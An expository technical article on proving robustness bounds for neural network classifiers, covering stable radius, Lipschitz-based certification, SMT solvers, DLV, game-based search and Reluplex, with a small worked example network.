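# The maximum stable space around a neural network's input, and how solvers prove bounds on it

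## What the maximum stable space is, and what it means to bound it

The maximum stable space of a neural network classifier is the set of inputs around a given input that all receive the same prediction as it does. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. Researchers in neural network verification, the field that proves properties of trained networks mathematically, study these regions because a small change to an input can change the prediction. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic image that a network classifies as "go right or straight" but, after a change to a few pixels, classifies as "go left or straight". An altered input that changes the prediction is usually called an adversarial example.

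Testing altered inputs can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because any region around an input contains infinitely many points. Ruling them out takes a proof that covers the whole region. Nobody can write down the exact stable space for networks of practical size, so researchers use a program to prove that the prediction stays the same throughout some simple region around the input, often a ball or a box. The stable space is then at least as large as that region.

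### Scores, margins and balls

A classifier with n input features and m classes is a function f from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers. The m outputs are scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Take an input x0 whose predicted class is c. The margin at any other input x is

margin(x) = f_c(x) − (the highest score among the other classes at x).

The prediction is still c as long as the margin is positive, so a question about m scores reduces to the sign of one number. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) builds this reduction into the network by adding a final layer that computes the score differences.

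A perturbation is the list of changes that turns x0 into x. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0 contains every input in which no feature has changed by more than ε. It is a square when there are two features and a cube when there are three. Much of the verification literature uses this ball, partly because its constraints are simply one interval per feature.

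Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z) from its weighted sum z. It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern is the set of active units. Once the pattern is fixed, every unit either passes its weighted sum through or outputs zero, so the network becomes a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with one such function for each pattern that occurs.

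The maximum stable space of x0, or stable set for short, is the set of all inputs that can be reached from x0 along a continuous path on which the margin stays positive. The stable radius, written ε*, is the radius at which a ball growing around x0 first reaches an input with a different prediction.

"Maximum stable space" does not appear to be a fixed term in this literature. The nearest match is the "largest neighborhood" around an input in which the label does not change, which *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) aims to find. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "verifiable input space" for all inputs that meet a given output condition. Requiring the set to be connected to x0 is a choice, and authors who want every input with a given label drop that requirement. The choice matters because, as *LEVIS* notes, the space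 is often non-convex and discontinuous. This can happen even in a network with one input feature. Let score A be 1 and score B be ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2). The network predicts A below x = 1, B between 1 and 3, and A again above 3. If the set must be connected, the stable set of the input 0 is everything below 1. Inputs above 3 have the same label, but the input cannot change gradually from 0 to reach them without passing through B.

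### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units shows all of these quantities at once:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score A = 1
- score B = h1 + h2

At the input (0, 0) both hidden units output 0, so A wins 1 to 0 and the margin is 1. In general the margin is 1 − h1 − h2, so the prediction stays A as long as h1 + h2 is below 1. All four possible activation patterns of the two units occur. The table covers each one inside the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, which has area 4.

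| Active units | Where | Score B | Prediction is A when | Stable area in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 0 | always | 1 |
| h1 only | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 < 1 | 0.75 |
| h2 only | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 < 1 | 0.75 |
| both | x1 > \|x2\| | 2·x1 | x1 < 1/2 | 0.25 |

The sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), equals the largest of the four numbers 0, a, b and a + b. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, the stable set is the region where x1 < 1/2, x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 − x2 < 1. It has a vertical edge on the right, from (1/2, −1/2) to (1/2, 1/2), and two slanting edges that extend left from the endpoints of that edge. The region is unbounded to the left.

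The stable radius ε* is 1/2. If each input moves by less than 1/2, then x1 is below 1/2, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are below 1, and the prediction holds. At the point (1/2, 0), both hidden units output 1/2, so score B reaches 1 and A no longer leads.

The ball of that radius is a square with side 1 and area 1. The stable area inside the larger square is 2.75, so the best possible ball covers a little over a third of it. In a wider window the ball would cover an even smaller fraction, because the stable set extends forever to the left. The ball can't extend with it, because its radius is the same in every direction and is limited by how far the input can move to the right.

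### The whole set, the centred ball and the best region of a given shape

Three different things can therefore count as the answer to "how stable is this prediction?", and papers in the field pursue all three.

The most informative option is the whole set. The preimage of an output set is the set of all inputs that a function sends into it. For ReLU networks and others with piecewise-linear units, *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) shows that the preimage of a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) is a union of polyhedra, which may be unbounded. The table above is a small example, with one flat-sided piece per activation pattern. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, call exact computation intractable at scale and approximate the set from both sides. An under-approximation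 lies entirely inside the true set, and an over-approximation entirely contains it. They illustrate this with a network with two hidden layers of 10 ReLU units that assigns a position on a square of ground to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "lot 1" is the patch of ground that the network labels as lot 1, which one can draw and compare with the real lot.

The largest stable ball centred on the input is a much more limited target than the whole stable space, because a single number, its radius, describes it. Finding it amounts to finding the nearest input with a different prediction, which Chehade and colleagues formulate as minimising distance. They treat covering the whole space as a separate task, for which they combine many balls with different centres.

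The largest region of a chosen shape lies between these. Liu and colleagues give every feature its own tolerance and look for the tolerances with the greatest product, which maximises the region's volume. In two dimensions the square becomes a rectangle. On the example network, a rectangle that keeps the ball's right, top and bottom sides and stretches left to x1 = −1 has area 1.5, compared with 1 for the ball. The rectangle has to be off-centre to gain area here, because with equal tolerances to the left and right of the input, the right-hand limit would apply on both sides. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) reports that these more flexible regions reveal robustness attributes of networks that ε-balls cannot identify.

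Calling a region "largest" also requires a way to compare sizes. Balls around one centre are easy to compare, because each contains all the smaller ones. But two rectangles may each extend beyond the other, and volume is then one reasonable way to choose between them. A user who cares mostly about x1 might prefer a region with less volume that reaches further along that axis.

### One radius, several names

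The radius has collected names from each group that worked on it, and the definitions behind the names do not quite coincide.

The term "critical ε" comes from Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They define it as the largest ℓ∞ perturbation size at which no perturbed input can be misclassified, while some larger perturbation provably causes misclassification. They compute it only for inputs that the network classifies correctly. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the "minimum adversarial distortion" as the smallest perturbation, in a chosen ℓp norm, over all adversarial examples, which makes it the first unsafe size rather than the last safe one. Bosman and colleagues remark that in theory the two differ by an indistinguishably small amount, and on the example network both are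 1/2. In practice they can differ by more, because a search tests only certain values of ε.

The "maximum safe radius" of Wu and colleagues has two extra parameters. The first is a target class, so a network with ten classes has nine such radii at each input, and the stable radius is the smallest of them. The second is a search distance d. If no adversarial example of the target class lies within d, the definition sets the radius to a value just above d. For the example network with d = 0.3, the formula would return slightly more than 0.3, although the prediction is stable out to 0.5. Some such convention is necessary because the stable radius is infinite for a network that gives every permitted input the same class. This case is an exception to the claim in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that adversarial examples always exist beyond some perturbation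 size.

*DualApp* (2022) uses "certified lower bound" for the largest ε at which the network is robust, which is the stable radius itself. Elsewhere, and in what follows, the term means any radius or region in which the prediction has been proved not to change, however much smaller it is than the maximum.

The "maximum perturbation bound" differs most. Bosman and colleagues list it as another name for the critical ε and credit it to Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), but *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* defines it for the whole network, not for one input. For a class m, it is the greatest total change (an ℓ1 sum) that every input strongly classified as m can tolerate. "Strongly" means that the probability of m is at least α times that of any other class, and "tolerate" means that m stays among the k most probable classes. On the example network, with α = 2 and k = 1, an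 input is strongly classified as A if its margin is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The margin can fall by at most 2 for each unit of total change, so the bound for class A is about 0.35. The radius at (0, 0) is 0.5 in the same ℓ1 norm, so the two quantities differ even when measured the same way. With α = 1, the network-wide bound would drop to zero, because the strongly classified inputs would include ones on which A and B tie. Cheng and colleagues introduce α and k partly to avoid this.

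### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose a proof shows that the prediction is the same throughout some region around x0. If the region is connected and contains x0, as with a ball or box around x0, it must lie inside the stable set. If it is a ball of radius r, then ε* is at least r. The proof doesn't show whether inputs outside the region are stable. If the proof attempt fails, the region may still be stable, because the method may have been too crude to prove it.

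If someone instead finds an input at distance d from x0 with a different prediction, then ε* is at most d, because every ball of radius d or more contains that input. On the example network, the point (1, 0) gives score B the value 2, which proves that ε* is at most 1. The point (0.6, 0) also changes the prediction, which lowers the bound to 0.6. A search that finds no such input does not prove a lower bound, however many points it tries. If a thousand random points within distance 0.5 are all classified as A, that does not prove that the remaining points are too.

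Any successful attack therefore gives an upper bound, while a lower bound is hard to find, as Weng and colleagues observe. Wu and colleagues call the upper bound from an adversarial example an attack finds loose.

One way to get a lower bound by hand is to limit how fast the margin can fall. Weng and colleagues prove that if the difference between the predicted score and a rival's score changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, the prediction is safe against that rival up to a distance equal to the difference at the original input divided by L. On the example network, score B has slope (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (2, 0) in the four patterns, so moving each input by at most ε raises B by at most 2ε. The difference at (0, 0) is 1, so every ball of radius below 1/2 around that point is safe. The point (1/2, 0) gives an upper bound of 1/2, so the maximum stable radius is exactly 1/2.

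This is a consequence of choosing a tiny network. For larger networks, the exact value of L is itself hard to compute. Weng and colleagues estimate it from gradients at sampled points, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Their method runs on large image networks, but its score, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound without certifying one.

A cruder proof certifies a smaller radius. Within a ball of radius ε, h1 and h2 are each at most 2ε. Adding these limits gives B at most 4ε, which proves stability only for ε below 1/4, half the true radius. The bound is valid but too high, because h1 reaches its limit at the corner (ε, ε) and h2 at the corner (ε, −ε), so no input maximizes both. Most scalable methods make a similar trade, accepting a smaller certified region for a much faster proof.

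### What an SMT solver decides

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) is a program that decides whether a collection of logical constraints, for example over real numbers, can all hold at once. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) sets out the standard translation of a network into such constraints: a variable for each input feature, lower and upper limits on those variables, further variables for the value of each hidden unit before and after its activation, and equations for the weighted sums. The example network, with z1 and z2 for the values before activation, becomes:

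- −ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- h1 + h2 ≥ 1

The last line describes failure, meaning that score B has caught up with score A. The solver therefore searches for a counterexample. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial on one such verifier, presents the problem this way. If the solver returns SAT, it supplies values that satisfy all the constraints. At ε = 0.6, one such set of values has x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, and anyone can run the network on that input to confirm the flip. If the solver returns UNSAT, no values satisfy the constraints, so no counterexample exists in the ball. At ε = 0.4, score B can reach at most 0.8, and the result is UNSAT. A complete solver proves UNSAT by splitting on the cases of the ReLU units until every case ends in a contradiction.

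A SAT result gives an upper bound on the stable radius, and an UNSAT result gives a lower bound. UNSAT at ε = 0.4 also rules out counterexamples in every smaller ball, and SAT at ε = 0.6 means every larger ball contains one, so a user can approximate ε* by repeatedly halving the interval between the two bounds. The other main exact approach is mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can also minimise the distance to a counterexample directly.

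At exactly ε = 1/2, the result depends on how ties are treated. Isac counts a rival score that equals the original as a changed class, so (1/2, 0) is a counterexample and the query is SAT. *No Soundness in the Real World* requires only that all score differences be at least zero, so a tie passes and the same ball is robust. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) requires differences strictly above zero, so a tie fails, as it does for Isac. The stable radius is 1/2 under all three rules, which differ only in whether they count the boundary as safe.

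A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one reaches a conclusion on every query if given enough time. Deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in solving time in the worst case. Isac estimates that the search tree can grow to about 2 to the power of the network's size, but adds that optimisations often keep solving times reasonable.

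Users therefore set a time limit, and a query may end with no result. A timeout does not suggest that the ball is unsafe or that a proof is close. It leaves a range of ε undecided between the largest value with an UNSAT result and the smallest with a SAT result. Bosman and colleagues call the width of this range the verification gap and report the lower end of the range as a conservative estimate of the critical ε. If the solver proves 0.003 safe and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the next larger value they test, the estimate is 0.003 and the gap is only the spacing between tested values. The gap is wider when queries between the two results time out. In their tests on 12 small digit classifiers, with an hour per query, there were 61 interruptions (timeouts, memory failures and other errors) across 2,301 pairs of network and image. Larger networks had more interruptions and looser bounds.

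An UNSAT result also concerns the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step.

### Stable does not mean correct

All the definitions so far compare the network's output on a perturbed input with its own prediction at x0, not with the true label. If (0, 0) really belongs to class B, the example network misclassifies it, but its stable radius is still 1/2, and the certificate guarantees that the network makes the same mistake throughout the ball. Bosman and colleagues avoid this by leaving out misclassified inputs. Other papers blur the distinction. *DualApp* introduces robustness as classifying an input correctly under manipulation, but its formal definition requires only that the output stay the same.

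A network can also be too stable. Wu and colleagues distinguish the boundary a network has learned from the true boundary between the classes, and place adversarial examples mostly where the two differ. A learned boundary that lies too far out makes the stable set larger but the classifier worse. If every input with x1 above 1/4 actually belonged to class B, the example network would still have its certified ball of radius 1/2, but it would misclassify a quarter of that ball.

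## Searching a neighbourhood point by point with Z3

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues made an early attempt to use an SMT solver on image classifiers of realistic size. They judged that writing a whole network as one set of constraints would not scale, so they replaced the infinitely many inputs around an image with a finite set of points and checked the prediction at each one. They used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to work out how far apart the points should be and to trace changes inside the network back to images. They ran their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), on a network with 138 million parameters. DLV's "safe" answers hold for the inputs between the points only under an assumption, which members of the same group later replaced with a limit on how fast the network's scores can change.

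### Regions, manipulations and ladders

The user first chooses a region around the image, such as a small ball, in which a person would give every point the same label. The network is safe for that region if it also gives every point the same class. Huang and colleagues call the list of outputs from a hidden layer's units an activation. A region in that layer is a set of activations, and the same definition of safety applies to it.

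A manipulation moves one point to another, for example by adding 1 to one feature and subtracting 1 from another. Each manipulation covers the box that has the two points as opposite corners. The search starts from the image and applies manipulations one after another until it leaves the region. Huang and colleagues call the points on such a route a ladder. If the search follows every possible ladder and the boxes together cover the region, then a finite set of visited points represents the whole region.

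A point inside a box could still have a different class from the corners. A manipulation is minimal if it can't be split into two smaller manipulations that meet at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. When every manipulation is minimal, any change of class shows up at one of the visited points.

The one-input network described earlier, which predicts B between 1 and 3 and A elsewhere, shows what goes wrong when manipulations are not minimal. Suppose the region runs from −4 to 4 around the input 0, and each manipulation moves the input by 4. The search visits −4, 0 and 4, finds A each time, and wrongly returns "safe". The move from 0 to 4 is not minimal because a shorter move, from 0 to 2, already changes the class to B.

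Huang and colleagues prove that no search will find a change of class in a safe region. They also prove the converse, that a region is safe if a complete search finds no change, provided that the manipulations are minimal. Without that condition the converse fails, as in the one-input example. Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, avoids the condition by handling continuous regions directly. *Reluplex* (2017) makes the same criticism of DLV, that an UNSAT result holds only if the finite points correctly represent the infinite region.

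Huang and colleagues defend the grid by pointing out that digital images are discrete. Each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so with a step of one level, no valid image lies between neighbouring points, and a complete search would settle the question for valid images. But if every pixel of a 28 × 28 image may stay the same or move one level either way, there are 3^784 images to check. Huang and colleagues describe this unit-step search as "exhaustive, albeit impractical", and call it intractable in general to determine whether a given set of larger manipulations is minimal.

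### How Z3 carries the search from layer to layer

DLV tries to get around this by starting with coarse steps and refining them as it moves deeper into the network. In the starting layer, it selects the units whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, on the assumption that changing these is most likely to change the class. A manipulation moves any subset of the selected units up or down, each by a fixed span, and leaves the other units unchanged.

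If no visited point has a new class, DLV moves to the next layer. There it needs a region large enough to cover the previous region when mapped back, and steps small enough that a sequence of them can reproduce each step of the previous layer. Both requirements are logical formulas of the form "for every old step there is a sequence of new ones", and Z3 looks for region sizes and spans that satisfy them. The search ends when DLV finds a change of class or reaches the output layer.

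DLV also uses Z3 when a changed activation in a hidden layer leads to a new class, because there may be no image that produces that activation. For layers with piecewise-linear functions, Z3 searches backwards, layer by layer, for such an image, and DLV discards the activation if there is none.

Two shortcuts weaken the guarantee in practice. Exact refinement produced spans so small that the search took too much computation, so Huang and colleagues accept a sequence of new steps that comes within a chosen tolerance of the old one. They also divide the selected units into small groups, which they call features, and assume that the features are independent. With three possible values per unit, 150 units have about 10^71 combinations, whereas a group of five has 243. If the features interact, the search can miss a change of class that requires a particular combination of values across several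 features.

### What DLV found

In their smallest experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11) they took a square reaching 1 in each direction and checked nine points, the centre and eight others one step away. All nine had the same class, so the network counted as safe with respect to those manipulations, although the square contained a change of class. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, where it selected two units and generated a different set of points, one of which had the other class when mapped back to the plane. Refinement found the change of class here, but a search that finds nothing in any layer might still be too coarse.

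The network for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, had 600,810 parameters and 21,632 units in its first layer. DLV could change up to 150 of these units by 1 in either direction. For most images it found a change of class after altering fewer than 100 units, taking up to several minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. When only 40 units could change, the search reached the output layer on some images without finding a change of class. This result covers changes to only 40 units in a hidden layer, so it does not give a radius around the image that could be compared with the stable radius.

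DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find an adversarial example for a network with about 1.25 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. On traffic signs, it changed the class of an 80 speed limit sign to a 30 speed limit in seconds, and the class of a stop sign to a 30 speed limit in about 20 minutes. On VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, it changed the class of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 of the 3.2 million units in the second layer. For another street sign, it found no change of class when altering up to 20,000 units.

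On 500 MNIST images, DLV's single-path search found adversarial examples for 98% when it could change 450 units, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.27. JSMA, an attack that uses the network's derivatives to choose pixels and offers no guarantee, succeeded on 99% at an average distance of 0.11, so its upper bounds on the stable radius were tighter on average. On one digit, a DLV search over many paths found a closer adversarial example than JSMA, at a distance of 0.14 against 0.17, but searching many paths can take longer.

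*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the framework is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. That is true of a complete search with minimal manipulations, but DLV did not search images that way. The computation needed for verification also grows exponentially with the number of features, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) repeats in its review of the method. Huang and colleagues justified these limits by the size of the networks they could handle. In 2017 Reluplex had handled networks with about 300 ReLU units, while their MNIST network had 630,016.

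### Replacing the assumption with a Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its value can change. Weng and colleagues use one, L, to turn a margin into a safe distance. Wu and colleagues use one to draw definite conclusions about the inputs between two grid points, and they note that every network with bounded inputs in their study has such a constant.

Each checked point then has a certified ball around it. The ball's radius is the margin at that point divided by the largest sum of the predicted class's Lipschitz constant and a rival class's. In the example network with two inputs, the constants in ℓ∞ distance are 0 for score A and 2 for score B. The margin at (0, 0) is 1, so a single evaluation there certifies a radius of 1/2, which is the full stable radius.

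A grid of points can partly make up for a looser constant. The cruder limit of 4 for score B certifies a radius of only 1/4 from the centre. A grid with spacing 0.08 over the ball of radius 0.4 has 11 × 11 = 121 points. The smallest margin on it is 0.2, so every point certifies a ball of radius at least 0.2/4 = 0.05. Every input in the ball of radius 0.4 is within 0.04 of a grid point, so the 121 evaluations certify that whole ball. Certifying a radius of 0.49 takes roughly 10,000 points, because the margin shrinks towards the boundary and the spacing has to shrink with it. With 784 features instead of two, even the coarser grid would have 11^784 points.

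Wu and colleagues state this as a general theorem. If the certified ball around every grid point has a radius of at least half the diagonal of a grid cell, then the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true maximum safe radius by at most that half-diagonal.

The condition is restrictive for high-dimensional inputs. Neighbouring grid points are one step apart, so a safe point next to a point with a different class can have a certified radius of at most one step. The condition requires a radius of at least half a cell's diagonal, which is 14 steps in Euclidean distance for an image with 784 pixels. For such an image, it can therefore hold at every grid point only if they all have the same class, and then it proves that the whole neighbourhood is safe. Upper bounds remain valid when the condition fails, because any adversarial example gives one regardless of the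 grid. A lower bound needs the condition only inside the smaller ball that it certifies.

All of this depends on having a valid Lipschitz constant. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which introduces the tool DeepGO, shows that several kinds of layer that do not translate directly into linear constraints are Lipschitz continuous, and computes a constant from their activation functions and parameters. DeepGO then uses global optimisation to search for the lowest and highest values of the output. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the search for the lowest value works when one feature varies. Lines from two evaluated points slope down towards each other as steeply as the constant allows. Between those points, the function can't go below the height at which the lines cross, so that height is a lower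 bound. The function is evaluated next at the input where they cross.

On the one-input network, the margin of A is 1 at both 0 and 4 and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the two lines cross at x = 2 at a height of −1. The margin at 2 is also −1, so the third evaluation finds both the class change that the coarse grid missed and the lowest margin in the interval.

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis* estimates the constant as the steepest slope seen so far times a factor greater than 1. The lower bound on the margin is guaranteed only if this estimate is at least as large as the true constant. The estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, but not necessarily after a finite number of steps. With only the points 0 and 4, the steepest slope seen is zero, so the estimate is also zero and the lower bound comes out as 1, which is too high by 2.

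### Bounding the radius with a two-player game

Even with a known constant, the grid is far too large to check in full. Wu and colleagues organise the search as a game in which two players take turns altering an image. Player I picks a feature (a group of pixels), and Player II moves one value in that group up or down by one grid step. Play stops when the image reaches the target class or has moved further than a set distance from the original. To compute the maximum safe radius, both players minimise the final distance, so perfect play gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. In a second version, Player I plays against Player II, and the result measures how robust the individual features are.

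Two algorithms approach this value from opposite sides:

- Monte Carlo tree search plays many partly random games and keeps the closest adversarial example so far. Its distance is an upper bound, which can only fall as the search continues.
- Admissible A* always expands the image with the lowest total of distance already travelled and estimated distance remaining. The estimate is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constants, as above, so it never exceeds the real remaining distance. Once the search has examined every image up to a given distance without finding an adversarial example, that distance is a lower bound for the grid.

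For one MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report that after a few iterations the upper bound was 2.84 and the lower bound 0.012, both in Euclidean distance. The upper bound was more than 200 times the lower bound, and the true radius could be anywhere between them. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.012 is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three of the 255 grey levels. Each iteration of the tree search typically took minutes, and the A* iterations went from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

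The bounds converge if the search runs to the end. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu (2020) treats converging bounds as a separate kind of guarantee from an exact answer or a one-sided bound. In practice, the search takes too long to finish. The computation time is polynomial in the number of grid steps across the neighbourhood but exponential in the number of input features, and Wu and colleagues estimate the size of the game tree at roughly 1000^20 for images like those in MNIST. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) face a similar problem when they measure distance by the number of changed pixels. They prove that computing the radius exactly is NP-hard and also compute bounds that tighten over time instead.

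The game was more successful as an attack. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with a limit of ten minutes per image, it changed 6.1 pixels on average to alter the class and took about 4 seconds, while DLV changed 13.0 pixels and took 181 seconds. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues let A* overestimate the remaining distance, which speeds up the search for adversarial examples but means the result no longer provides a lower bound.

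## Reluplex and Marabou: exact SMT proofs for ReLU networks

DLV could miss a change of class between its grid points, and using Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps took too many evaluations for images. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and three colleagues published *Reluplex*, an algorithm that decides queries about a whole continuous region without a grid. Its successor, the verifier Marabou, is still in use in 2026.

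### Turning the question into constraints

Most of the constraints in a robustness query are linear: the limits on each feature, the weighted sums, and the requirement that a rival class score at least as high as the predicted one. With several rival classes, the user can run one query per rival, and the prediction is stable in the ball if every query returns UNSAT.

The only nonlinear constraint is the one that links a unit's values before and after activation, h = max(0, z). A general-purpose SMT solver can split it into two cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, the remaining problem is linear.

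The example network has two units and therefore four linear problems. At ε = 0.4 they come out as follows:

- With neither unit active, h1 + h2 is 0.
- With only h1 active, the sum is x1 + x2, which is at most 0.8.
- With only h2 active, the sum is x1 − x2, which is also at most 0.8.
- With both active, the sum is 2·x1, again at most 0.8.

A counterexample needs a sum of at least 1, so no pattern contains one. The answer is UNSAT, and every input within 0.4 of (0, 0) keeps the prediction A.

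Enumerating patterns works for two units, but a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues observed this growth in practice too, which limits enumeration to very small networks.

### The simplex method

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear equations and bounds has a solution. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may violate their bounds. At any moment, simplex can change some variables directly, and the equations determine the rest.

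When a determined variable is out of bounds, simplex searches its equation for a free variable that can move in a direction that helps correct the violation. It swaps the roles of the two variables, a step called a pivot, and moves the out-of-bounds variable to its bound. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the process repeats. It ends when every variable is within its bounds, which gives a solution, or when an out-of-bounds variable has no such free variable in its equation, which proves that no solution exists.

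In the example network at ε = 0.4, for the pattern in which only h1 is active, the sum x1 + x2 has to reach 1. Simplex can raise x1 and x2 to at most 0.4 each, which brings the sum to 0.8, so the problem has no solution.

### Repairing broken ReLU pairs

Like simplex, Reluplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds. It also lets a pair (z, h) temporarily violate h = max(0, z). It first fixes every variable that is out of bounds, then repairs a broken pair by setting h to max(0, z) or z to h. If a repair pushes a variable out of bounds again, Reluplex goes back to fixing out-of-bounds variables.

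The table shows one possible run on the example network at ε = 0.6, where each input must stay between −0.6 and 0.6 and h1 + h2 must be at least 1.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the sum is below 1 |
| Raise h1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | h1 does not match z1 |
| Raise z1 to 1 through x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 is above 0.6, and h2 does not match z2 |
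| Lower x1 to 0.6 and raise x2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | h2 does not match z2 |
| Raise h2 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with the counterexample (0.6, 0.4), where score B is 1.2 and score A is 1. Other counterexamples exist, such as (0.55, 0), where both hidden units output 0.55, so score B is 1.1. In this run Reluplex never had to decide in advance which units were active.

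### Splitting only when repairs keep failing

Repairs don't always converge. In the last step of the table, Reluplex could have kept the sum at 1 and lowered h1 to 0.8. Then h1 would no longer match z1. Lowering z1 to fix this would change x2 and therefore z2, so repairing each unit would keep breaking the other.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair. When a pair's count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and the unit is linear in each. Researchers call this lazy splitting because the solver splits only after repairs have failed. The search must end, because in the worst case Reluplex splits every unit and each remaining case is an ordinary simplex problem, so the algorithm is complete.

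Splits take a lot of computation, and Reluplex avoids many of them by deducing tighter bounds as it runs. If the bounds show that z can't be negative or that h must be positive, the unit is active. If they show that z is always negative, the unit is inactive. Neither case needs a split.

On the example network at ε = 0.4, this is enough to settle the query without any split:

1. z1 and z2 lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so h1 and h2 are at most 0.8.
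2. A counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 1, so h1 and h2 must each be at least 0.2.
3. A unit with a positive output is active, so h1 = z1 and h2 = z2.
4. The sum is then z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 0.8. This contradicts the requirement that it be at least 1, and the answer is UNSAT.

The same steps work for every radius below 1/2, the maximum stable radius. The crude hand proof started from the same limits on h1 and h2 but certified only 1/4. Reluplex certifies a larger radius because it assumes that a counterexample exists and uses that assumption to tighten the bounds.

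Two more techniques shorten the search. If Reluplex finds a contradiction after eight nested splits and it follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once. It can also shrink a variable's range slightly when this fixes a unit as active or inactive. Any counterexample in the smaller range is genuine, but an UNSAT result there does not rule out counterexamples in the original range.

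Katz and colleagues implemented Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded 10^−6. They say these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

### Why the worst case stays hard

*Reluplex* also proves that deciding these queries is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. These queries are in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. To show that they are also NP-complete, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each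 of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true.

The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and computes the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, y is 1, because the ReLU stops a clause with two or three true terms from counting for more. The network then adds up the outputs of all n clauses, so the total is n only if every clause is true.

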